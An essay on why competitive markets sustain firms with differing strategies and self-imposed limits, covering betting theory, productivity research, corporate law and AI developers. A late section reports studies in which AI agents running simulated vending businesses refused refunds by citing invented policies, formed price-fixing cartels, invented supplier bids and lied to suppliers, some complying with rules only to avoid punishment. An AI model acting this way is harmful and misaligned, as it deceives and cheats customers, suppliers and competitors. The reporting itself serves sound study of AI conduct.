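*On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that a gambler who wants the highest average wealth should stake everything, or as much as the rules allow, however small her advantage. If she keeps playing this way, she will almost certainly be ruined. The average is high only because a tiny number of gamblers never lose and become extremely rich. The chance of winning even ten bets in a row is about 0.6%.

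To find typical growth, one averages the logarithm of wealth instead. If p is the chance of winning and f the share staked, growth per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f = 2p − 1, or 20% in the example. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out this rule in the 1950s, and Miller (2025) derives it step by step in *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games*. Growth falls back to zero at a stake of about 39%. According to *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018), a gambler who stakes less than this eventually sees wealth grow without limit, and one who stakes more is eventually ruined.

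Any stake up to about 39% therefore lets a gambler survive and prosper, but only one stake lets her dominate. If a woman always stakes 10% and a man always stakes 20%, then after 1,000 typical bets she is more than 3 million times richer than when she began but has only about 0.6% of their combined wealth. Like David, the less patient investor who fell behind Clara without going bankrupt, she still lives comfortably despite having lost almost all of her share.

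In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017), 61 people played this game. Most were finance and economics students or young finance professionals, who might have been expected to play it well. Each received $25 and had half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew came up heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at $250. In simulations, someone who steadily staked between 10% and 20% of their money had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the players reached it, while 28% lost practically everything and 18 people bet all they had on a single toss.

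The remaining 51% survived but finished with an average of $75, far less than a simple rule would probably have earned them.

*On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) uses the same mathematics to explain why rich families lose their fortunes, and suggests that most people stake more than the critical share. The experiment doesn't support that claim directly, because the average bet was only 15% of a player's money. Players got into trouble because their bets varied from very small to everything they had.

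The same distinction helps to reconcile Dutta and Radner with economists who reached the opposite conclusion. As Blume and Easley explain, the most profitable firms come to dominate in Winter and Nelson's model, where prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology. Profit in that model means earnings, which firms reinvest, whereas Dutta and Radner's maximizers pay it out to their owners. In a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, Friedman would be right about most of the wealth, which a few profit maximizers hold, but wrong about most of the firms, which aim at survival.

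How much the distinction matters depends on whether the leaders change conditions for everyone else. The cautious gambler loses nothing when the man beside her gets richer, because the house pays them both. But a slow-growing firm may have to close if its rivals' growth pushes prices down.

Blume and Easley found that when prices depend on how capital is divided among firms, a method can stop being the most profitable as the firms using it expand. The industry may then never stabilize, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

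### Firms that all make the best choice

A strategy can be best for each firm and still be dangerous for a group of firms that all follow it. Kuhle's *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) illustrates this with two ferries, one sound and one leaking. Every sensible passenger boards the sound ferry, while foolish passengers may board either. If the sound ferry happens to sink and the leaking one stays afloat, all the surviving passengers are foolish ones.

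In Kuhle's model, firms choose between methods A and B in each period. Method A works with a probability P of more than one half, and B works whenever A fails. Firms that choose the wrong method close. Firms that want the best chance of surviving always choose A, so the first period in which A fails closes all of them. The table follows three groups of a million firms when P is 90% and A works for nine periods and then fails.

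| | All choose A | Each chooses A 90% of the time | Each chooses A half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's chance of surviving a period | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| Firms left after nine good periods | 1,000,000 | 387,420 | 1,953 |
| Firms left after the bad one | 0 | 38,742 | 977 |

The firms that always choose A look far superior for nine periods. Kuhle proved that they will all fail eventually, while some of the firms that choose at random will survive to any given date. The proof assumes an unlimited number of firms. A million firms choosing by coin toss would be down to about one survivor after twenty periods, so without new entrants they would die out as well.

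This model gives a firm no reason to choose at random. Random choice lowers the firm's own chance of surviving a period from 90% to 82% or less, and the benefit goes to the group, which the firm may not care about. After a bad period, the only survivors would be firms that had made what looked like a mistake, and an observer would learn little from copying them.

Kuhle found the same pattern among investors. Those who want to avoid a disastrous loss all spread their money across the whole market, so a deep enough crash closes all their funds together. Investors who each pick a single asset at random are more likely to fail individually, but a few will have picked one that holds its value. The pattern requires a shock that hits everyone who made the same choice, because if each firm's luck were independent, maximizers would fail one at a time.

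It also requires that a firm gain nothing from being among the few that choose differently. Suppose instead that ten firms compete for a market worth 100, and those that survive the period divide it equally. If nine choose A and one chooses B, each of the nine has a 90% chance of receiving a ninth of the market, and the tenth has a 10% chance of receiving all of it. Each firm's expected share is worth 10, and none can do better by switching. Firms that maximized expected profit would split nine to one between the methods, and at least one would survive whichever method failed.

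## How many different strategies real industries sustain

In the last example, nine firms used one method and a tenth used another, but an economist can get almost any mix from a model by changing its assumptions. So to know how much variety real industries hold, we have to measure it, and to do that we first have to decide what makes one set of options larger than another.

### Three ways to measure a set of options

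The simplest measure is the number of options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) worked out what a person has to believe in order to rely on it. They began with three axioms about how much freedom a set of options gives to whoever chooses from it:

1. Any two sets that contain a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
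2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together these axioms leave counting the options as the only possible measure of freedom. Suppose a shoemaker can open a museum, a repair shop or a school. By the first axiom, having only the museum offers as much freedom as having only the repair shop. By the third, adding the school to both sets keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second axiom, larger sets offer more than smaller ones.

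Suppose that the shoemaker's options are a museum, a factory that sells shoes at $60, and the same factory selling them at $61. The same steps imply that a choice between the two prices offers as much freedom as a choice between the museum and one of the prices, which few people would accept. The third axiom is at fault, because adding the $61 factory gives almost no extra freedom to a shoemaker who already has the $60 factory, but a good deal to one who has only the museum. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

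In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, the economist James Foster instead lists the preferences that the chooser might have and checks, under each one, whether the best option in one set is at least as good as the best in the other. If the shoemaker might care most about income or about preserving old tools, and $60 is the more profitable price, then the museum and the $60 factory serve her in both cases, while the two prices serve her only if she cares most about income. The result depends on which preferences are on the list, and when there is just one, options other than the best add nothing.

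These ideas suggest measuring three things about firms' strategies: how many earn the required return, how much those differ from each other, and whether they differ in something people value. The three measurements can lead to quite different conclusions.

| Viable strategies | Number | Distance apart | Difference in something people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a loaf at any price from $3.00 to $3.19 | 20 | Small | Almost none |
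| Baking the loaf in a wood-fired oven or on an automated line | 2 | Large, in equipment and skills | Little, if nobody minds how it is made |
| Making the same chocolate bar with or without child labor | 2 | Small, since the bars are identical | Large |

Economists have not directly measured any of these for a whole industry. They do have detailed figures on what firms spend, produce and sell, so most of the evidence is about how differently firms perform.

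### Productivity gaps within an industry

If competition left room only for the best method, firms that made the same thing would need about the same inputs to make it. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, surveyed the research on whether they do. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from all its inputs combined. A common version is

A = Y / (Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Mᶜ)

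where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and M is materials. The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output responds to each input. Two firms with the same inputs but different outputs therefore have different values of A.

Within an average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than 5. The American industries are narrow, and *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) gives saw blade manufacturing as an example.

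Productivity gaps between plants last too long to come from one good or bad year. When economists predict a plant's productivity from its productivity the year before, the coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a plant with a lead keeps 60% to 80% of it the next year, on average. If the lead came only from a lucky year, none of it would remain. But if the same fraction carried over every year, only 8% to 33% of a lead would remain after five years, so the plants at the top also change places a good deal.

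Part of the gap comes from bad measurement. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with better-trained workers or newer machines than the records show will look more productive than it is. Census forms also contain blanks and mistakes. But errors would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. If productivity follows a bell curve and errors make up half of its measured variance, the true ratio is still about 1.58.

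These figures support Alchian's claim that a firm can survive without using the best method, but they are weaker evidence of how many good strategies there are. The less productive saw blade plant may follow the same strategy as its rival and simply be badly run. Its owners also have no extra money to spend on a purpose of their own, because the plant has lost it through waste. Firms still face some pressure to be productive, since Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry economists have studied.

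### Cheap loaves and popular loaves

Most of these studies measure output by sales revenue, because few firms report how many units they sell. Revenue combines the quantity a firm sells with the price it charges, and either can keep the firm in business. If two bakeries each spend $100 a day on inputs, one can match the other's revenue by selling fewer loaves at a higher price.

| | Loaves | Price | Revenue | Profit |
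|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient bakery | 120 | $1.00 | $120 | $20 |
| Popular bakery | 80 | $1.50 | $120 | $20 |

The two bakeries are equally productive when measured by revenue, but the first is 50% more productive when measured by loaves. If market selection depended only on physical efficiency, the second, more popular bakery would struggle to survive, yet it earns just as much by charging more per loaf.

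*Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries in which quantities and prices could be observed separately. More efficient producers tended to charge less, as in the example. Efficiency and strong demand both helped producers survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects because they mixed the two together. Markets therefore select for profitability, which a firm can achieve in more than one way. An earlier version of the paper also found that young producers charged lower prices than established ones, so revenue figures had made them look less efficient than they were.

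But a high price doesn't prove that a firm has a distinctive strategy. The second bakery may sell a better loaf, or it may sell an ordinary one in a village where the next bakery is twenty miles away. Weak competition gives the village baker some freedom, which she would lose if a rival opened across the street. A baker with a better loaf might keep that freedom.

### How strongly markets favor efficient firms

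Many models of competition make a firm's share of the market depend on its lead over the average firm:

Δs = f(π − Π) × s

Here s is the firm's market share, Δs is the change in it, π is the firm's productivity, Π is the industry average, and f is a function that rises with the firm's lead, π − Π. If f multiplies the lead by 0.1, a firm with 10% of the market and productivity half a unit above average gains half a percentage point in a year. When f is nearly flat, more productive firms gain little market share from the others, and less productive methods can last for decades.

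Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, looked for this effect among Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004. Their data covered firms with at least 20 employees. They measured productivity as value added per employee, profitability as operating margin divided by sales, and growth as the change in sales. For each industry they estimated

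Y = c + αX + u + ε

where X might be productivity and Y growth, u is a constant for each firm, and ε is the unexplained remainder. They then calculated (α × σX / σY)², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much X or Y varies. This gives the share of the variation in Y that goes with variation in X. The table shows the averages across industries, first for single years and then for periods of four or five years.

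| | Italy, yearly | France, yearly | Italy, longer periods | France, longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and profitability | 35% | 42% | 36% | 27% |
| Productivity and growth | 12% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Profitability and growth | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

In their discussion, Bottazzi and colleagues treat these figures as shares of only the variation the whole equation explains, so they describe productivity's contribution to yearly growth as typically below 5%. The formula gives shares of all the variation, so the link is stronger than they say, though still weak. Efficient firms earned clearly higher margins but did not grow much faster. Over the longer periods, the effect of productivity on growth was indistinguishable from zero in about half the industries.

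The productivity gap between Italian firms widened between 1991 and 2004. In 1991, a firm at the 95th percentile of its industry produced between 2.8 and 6.0 times as much per employee as one at the 5th, depending on the industry. By 2004, the range was 3.3 to 8.6. France had a similar trend. When industries became more productive, it was mostly because individual firms improved, not because efficient firms took business from the rest.

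Bottazzi and colleagues concluded that firms have considerable "behavioural freedom" over how much to invest, what to charge, whether to export and which new products to try. They suggested that firms that look like competitors often are not. Ferrari and Fiat both make cars, but they serve different buyers and differ in how much room they have to grow. An efficient owner may also prefer a comfortable profit to a larger factory.

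Their method gave every firm its own constant, so it measured whether a firm grows faster when it is more productive than usual, and left out most of the advantage of a firm that is always more productive than its rivals. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tried to fix this by including each firm's average productivity, and also allowed for delayed effects. They studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Selection was still weak in all four countries, although stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. Improvements in productivity affected growth more than a high level of productivity did.

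A weak link between productivity and growth can still matter a great deal over a long period. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a strategy that makes them grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, while individual firms' yearly growth has a standard deviation of 20 points, about what Dosi and colleagues found in France. The better strategy then accounts for only about 0.25% of the yearly variation in growth. After fifty years, however, a typical firm that uses it will be 2.7 times as large as one that doesn't. Much of the yearly variation does seem close to random, because a firm's growth in one year predicts very little about its growth in the next.

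Neither study followed the firms that opened or closed. Both cite research that found about half of new firms in the countries with data fail within five years. Competition could therefore be harsh at the start and mild for firms that survive. Gans, Scott and Stern advise founders, who choose between promising strategies in those early years, when competition may be harsh.

### Wineries run for love

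Productivity data can't show whether an owner has unusual aims or is a bad manager, but a survey of owners might. In *Love or Money?*, Scott Morton and Podolny (2002) asked California winery owners why they were in the business and compared their answers with the quality and prices of their wine. Of about 180 who answered, 59% named love of wine as a motive and 56% named the way of life. Owners with such motives charged more for wine of a given quality. They were also more likely to make high-quality wine, while profit-minded owners were less likely to.

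Scott Morton and Podolny argue that owners like these accept a lower financial return because they enjoy the product and the work. This makes the survival criterion easier for them to meet. Suppose fine wine returns 5% a year and outside investors require 8%. An owner for whom making fine wine is worth another 3% of her capital a year will stay in business, as long as she doesn't rely on those investors.

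Her choice also affects other owners' choices. An earlier version of *Love or Money?* (Scott Morton and Podolny, 1998) suggested that enough owners like her can keep profit-seeking firms out of the high-quality part of the market. In the example, they might be why fine wine returns only 5%. They also compete less aggressively on price, which helps profit-seeking wineries in the rest of the market. So an industry may have room for both kinds of owner even if not every owner can choose between the two strategies.

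Excellence may reduce profit less in other places. *Does Excellence Pay Off?* (Castriota and Fedele, 2021) studied 1,052 Italian wineries from 2006 to 2015 and found that a reputation for quality made no difference to the return on invested capital. Equal returns show that the industry sustains both strategies, but not that each owner could make whichever wine she prefers. The bakeries and cafés on the street described earlier also earned equal returns, and none of their owners could switch without losing money. To learn whether a particular winery could follow either strategy, researchers would have to study wineries that switched from one to the other.

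### Companies owned by foundations

In northern Europe, charitable or family foundations control some large businesses. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's report of a talk by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen, lists Bosch, Maersk, Novo Nordisk and the Tata Group among his examples of foundation-controlled businesses. These foundations usually aim to keep the company alive, give to charity and support the founding family.

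Foundation-owned companies commonly earn about as much as other companies but grow more slowly and take less risk. An economist might expect them to do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) points out that board members who don't own the profits have less reason to pursue them, and that a company that can't sell many shares to the public may run short of capital. But an owner that never intends to sell can wait longer for research to pay off.

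*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with others. It found that the foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Thomsen puts the difference in survival at a factor of five, as quoted in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. These companies resemble Dutta and Radner's steady payer, and a foundation with a controlling stake can turn away any buyer who is after the company's cash.

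Some of the difference in survival may have little to do with how the companies are run. Founders seldom set up a foundation to own a business that is about to fail, so these companies probably started out healthier than average. An ordinary company can also disappear from the records without failing, because a rival bought it at a good price. Still, foundation-owned companies account for about a tenth of Denmark's private business sector. They show that owners with aims other than profit can run large firms in competitive markets for a very long time, even if other owners could not copy their success.

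### Costco and Sam's Club

Costco and Sam's Club, which Walmart owns, both opened in 1983 and sell groceries and household goods in bulk to paying members. Costco pays its workers more. According to Mother Jones' *Costco vs. Wal-Mart* (2005), the average wage was $17.41 an hour at Costco and $12 at Sam's Club. Fortune (2024) reported that when Sam's Club raised its starting wage to $16 in 2024, Costco's was $19.50.

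Costco's higher wage need not make its labor more expensive relative to sales. Fortune's *A blueprint for creating better jobs and bigger profits* (2013) reports a calculation by the management researcher Zeynep Ton that Costco's sales per employee were nearly double those of Sam's Club. If that was also true in 2005 and employees worked similar hours, Costco paid about 45% more per hour than Sam's Club but spent roughly a quarter less on wages for each dollar of sales. Only 5.5% of Costco workers who had been there for at least a year left annually, about a quarter of the retail average. A 2006 study by Wayne Cascio, cited by the website Economy for Everyone, put operating profit per hourly employee at about $21,805 at Costco and $11,615 at Sam's Club.

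Sam's Club might not earn more if it paid Costco's wages. The National Center for Policy Analysis' *Should Walmart Imitate Costco?* argues that Costco and Walmart have different business models, with different products, customers and sources of revenue. Costco's members may be richer or buy more on each visit, which could explain both its higher sales per employee and its ability to pay well. Good wages and high sales could also depend on each other, in which case a rival that copied only the wages would pay more without selling more.

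Even so, two retailers have sold similar goods in the same country for more than forty years while paying quite different wages. This is only one pair of firms, but the difference matters a good deal to their workers.

### AI developers in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have also chosen different strategies. OpenAI has a very large consumer business in ChatGPT and began testing advertisements there in early 2026. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and has said that its assistant, Claude, will carry no advertising. Both keep the weights of their leading models private. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its weights. The companies' safety commitments differ too.

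There are several of these strategies, they are fairly far apart, and people value some of the differences between them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may care whether an advertiser is paying for the answer, and a hospital may want a model that it can run without sending patients' records to another company. But it is too early to know whether each strategy earns the required return, which is the test that matters most for survival.

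Money from outside the AI business keeps several of these developers going. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Google and Meta can pay for their models with advertising profits. Investors can sensibly fund more strategies than they expect to last. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of five developers, expecting that one will eventually be worth $100 million and the rest nothing, but not knowing which. The investor expects to double the $50 million, so all five get funded even though only one has a viable strategy.

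The investor might equally expect all five to do moderately well, and an outsider who saw only the funding could not tell which outcome the investor expected. Better evidence would come from developers that paid for training new models with customer revenue, kept doing so after rivals cut prices, and still followed different strategies.

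## What a self-imposed limit costs a competing firm

Some of the differences between AI developers are limits they have set for themselves, such as a promise to carry no advertising or to hold back a model that fails certain tests. How long such a limit lasts depends partly on its cost. The cost of a side constraint is the profit a firm loses by keeping it:

cost = π\* − π(L)

π\* is the return on the best plan available, given what rivals do, and π(L) is the return on the best plan that respects the limit. The limit costs nothing if the best plan already respects it. The firm can afford the limit if π(L) is at least the required return, but otherwise the limit will put it out of business.

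Suppose a chocolate maker refuses to buy cocoa picked by children, and its investors require 8.

| | Best return without the limit | Best return with it | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay extra for the bars | 12 | 12 | 0 | Free |
| They don't, and rivals are weak | 12 | 10 | 2 | Affordable |
| They don't, and rivals are strong | 9 | 7 | 2 | Fatal |

The limit costs 2 in each of the last two rows but, as Roe argued, only the firm with weak rivals can afford it. The other firm could keep the limit and survive only if it needed no outside money.

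The cost also depends on the firm's next-best option. A bank that refuses to lend to casinos can lend the same money to hotels at nearly the same rate, so it loses little even if casinos are very profitable. A cigarette company that refuses to sell nicotine has no similar product to sell instead.

The cost of obeying a law is the profit a firm forgoes minus the penalty it could expect for breaking the law. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* points out that a company may treat fines as a "cost of doing business" if misconduct brings in more than the expected fines. Suppose a price-fixing deal would earn a firm $10 million but carry a one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so obeying the law costs the firm $4 million on average. If the chance of a fine rises to one in two, the expected fine is $15 million and obeying is more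 profitable. A firm that treats the law as a side constraint will obey in both cases, but it gives up expected profit only in the first. In the second, a firm that only weighs the odds would obey too.

### What Delaware law allows

Even if a firm can afford a limit, its directors may have no legal right to impose it. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where two cases roughly show how much discretion directors have.

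In 1989, after the magazine publisher Time had agreed to merge with Warner Communications, a film and music company, Paramount offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash, and later $200. The shares had been trading at about $126. Time's directors turned Paramount down, partly to protect the magazines' editorial independence. They instead borrowed heavily to buy Warner in a deal that required no shareholder vote. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this in *Paramount v. Time*. It held that managing a company includes choosing the time frame for its goals, and that directors need not abandon a considered plan for a quick gain to shareholders.

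The decision gives directors more freedom to wait for profit than to sacrifice it. Time's directors argued that their plan would be better for the company in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess such business judgments. The chocolate maker's directors could make the same argument if they thought child labor would eventually ruin the brand. They could not honestly make it if they expected child labor to stay profitable forever and refused it anyway.

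Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-ads website craigslist, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, openly ran it as a community service and charged nothing for most ads. eBay owned about 28% of the company and had opened a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster feared that eBay might one day take control, perhaps after their deaths, and change craigslist's purpose. In 2008 they adopted several defenses, including a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive for a shareholder to buy more stock than the directors allow. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the rights plan. It held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot use such a defense to protect a policy of openly refusing to maximize the company's economic value for its stockholders.

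The court did not order craigslist to charge for its ads. Newmark and Buckmaster together owned most of the shares, so they could go on running the site much as before. But they had lost one way to keep their limit in place after they were gone.

Since 2013, Delaware has also let companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's main business became one in 2025. This status gives directors a better legal defense if they keep a limit that loses money, but the company still has to cover the loss.

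### How a public-spirited AI company would price

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what a company that cares about public welfare as well as profit would charge if it had a monopoly on AI that can do the work of people in a particular job. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's council of economic advisers.

A monopolist that maximizes profit follows Lerner's rule:

(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

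P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, which is what it costs to supply one more unit. The elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, the company keeps a third of the price as its margin, so it charges $15 for something that costs $10 to supply. Lehr and Restrepo's company follows a modified rule:

(P − MC) / P = M/ε, where M = 1 − μ + D + S

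M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit and 0 for one that sells at cost. The weight μ is how much the company values benefits to households compared with its own profit. D, which reflects the company's concern for the poor, raises the price of AI that replaces mostly poor people's work and lowers the price of AI that replaces mostly rich people's. S, which reflects the company's wish to avoid disrupting wages, always raises the price.

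Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. They assumed that AI could do each job at half the cost of a person, that the elasticity of demand for the work was 3, and that workers left affected jobs at a rate of 4% a year. They set μ at 0.5, which means the company will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The table shows how far above cost each kind of company would set its price.

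| What the company cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total economic benefit | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above the profit maximizer's | 50% |
| All of these, and the poor | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

The profit maximizer charges less at first because it is still competing with human workers. Concern for wages raises the price most at launch, and less as workers find other jobs. A company that cared equally about welfare and stability would therefore start near the profit-maximizing price and lower it later.

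Concern for the poor changes prices little. Cashiers are among the worst-paid workers in the United States, but many live with someone who earns more, so the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households earn no wages. When Lehr and Restrepo made the company's concern for the poor ten times stronger, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid work rose by only about one percentage point.

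The long-run rule also shows how much profit the company would give up. Suppose the AI costs $10 a unit to supply and a profit maximizer sells 100 units at $15.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Share of the maximum profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 100 | $500 | 0% |
| $14 | 123 | $492 | 2% |
| $13 | 154 | $461 | 8% |
| $12 | 195 | $391 | 22% |
| $11 | 254 | $254 | 49% |

The first dollar off the price costs the company very little, because extra sales nearly make up for it, but each further dollar costs more. At $12, the price Lehr and Restrepo's rule gives when μ is 0.5, the company loses 22% of its profit and sells almost twice as much. But if it had to earn $450 to repay the cost of developing the AI, it could not charge less than about $12.80.

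Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI company usually does the most good for the public by not exploiting its power over prices. They also argue against taxing such a company's AI to protect workers, because a monopolist already restricts supply. Their analysis leaves out the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it doesn't justify selling a dangerous system cheaply.

If several identical companies supply the AI, the long-run margin becomes (1 − μ)/(nε), where n is the number of companies. Two companies that care only about profit would then charge a markup of 20%, the same as a single company with a μ of 0.5. Because prices are already near cost, lowering them further does little good, and the main reason to depart from the profit-maximizing price becomes protecting workers, which means charging more. In the model, all the companies have the same values, so they raise prices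 together. A company that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals, whose AI would replace the workers anyway.

### AI agents told to maximize profit

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, people decide how the company should behave. But an owner who asks an AI agent to run a business for profit may leave the agent to decide how to treat customers, suppliers and rivals. In 2026 Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied these delegated choices with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings.

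The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the experiment. Soltes and Jung had 20 commercial AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set retail prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximize profit over the year, without telling them to break any rules or forbidding it.

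Agents turned down refund requests by calling defects normal product variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. Some fixed prices with their competitors. Three agents named their cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up after one found another undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents' written reasoning connected it to profit.

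The agents also had to pay $2 a day and a fee for the text they processed, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. According to the Gazette, which cites their reasoning logs, they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them outright, often without review. The misconduct in these cases seems to have come partly from saving effort, much as agents in the market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues became less accurate when they had to pay for longer output.

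The Gazette reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct but gives no rates for the different kinds. Andon Labs has published a few such rates from its tests of other models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, and its Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In five other runs where the models competed directly, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

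The rates in a real business could be quite different. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 sometimes used the excuse that the customers were only part of a simulation. A year earlier, Andon Labs had put AI agents in charge of real vending machines and seen almost the opposite problem. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit.

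### Whether a rule would have held, and at what price

An owner might try to prevent such misconduct by adding a few prohibitions to the instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested similar prohibitions in experiments where people could ask either a person or an AI model to cheat for them. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task made the models comply less often, but usually did not stop them completely. A rule against lying to suppliers might work better when the owner has asked only for profit, because it would not have to counter a direct request to cheat.

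A rule can also fail because it forbids the wrong behavior. In experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), pricing agents built on large language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on those prices. An owner who forbade agents to discuss prices with rivals might therefore still get prices like a cartel's.

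A model's commitment to a clear rule can weaken during a long task. In one run, Fable 5's reasoning ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later reconsidered it as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), its reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. A model that obeys only to avoid punishment may stop once it learns that nobody is checking. In a later test, agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and no one intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

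The agents' records allow a rough estimate of what honesty would have cost. Opus 4.6 ended one of Andon Labs' simulated years with about $8,017. In a summary quoted by the website Claude World, the model estimated that refusing refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars". If that means between $200 and $900, paying the refunds would have reduced the final balance by roughly 2% to 11%. Honest negotiation might have cost more, since Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount from one supplier after falsely claiming to buy from no one else. But a truthful buyer might have got part of that discount too.

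Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether restraint reduces profit. Claude Opus 5 reached a record balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with other agents. GPT-5.5 refused to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5. Distill Intelligence, a site that summarizes company news, says that GPT-5.5 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deception. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings to weak bargaining, empty shelves and scams. Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership".

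These models differ in skill as well as in conduct, so their balances can't show what a rule would cost. A better test would run the same model many times with the rule and many times without it, and compare the average profits. The simulation would also have to include customers who don't come back and regulators who impose fines, or it would overstate the cost of honesty.

According to TechRepublic, each model in the test of Opus 5 was told to make more money than the others. An agent with that goal gains by ruining a competitor even if it makes no extra money itself, as in the contests that Amir and colleagues studied. An owner who wanted a profitable business could remove this incentive without extra rules, and probably at little cost, by asking for profit instead of first place.

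### Limits that AI developers have kept and dropped

The companies that build these models face the same problem with larger sums at stake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models safely, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, until a new version dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was a side constraint, at least on paper. The new position depends on what rivals are doing, so it calls for a pause only when Anthropic is least likely to lose its place in the market by pausing.

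In the same month, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US defense department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In 2025, the department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. In response to the refusal, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its sales to defense contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

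Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion that February. By the end of July it was above $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. The defense contract was worth at most 1.4% of the February figure, even if the department had spent all of it in one year, so Anthropic could clearly afford the loss of the contract itself. But Anthropic loosened one limit and held firm on another within days, so the growth could be credited to loosening the first, if limits hurt sales, or to keeping the second, if limits attract customers. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, and Anthropic might have grown about as much without either decision.

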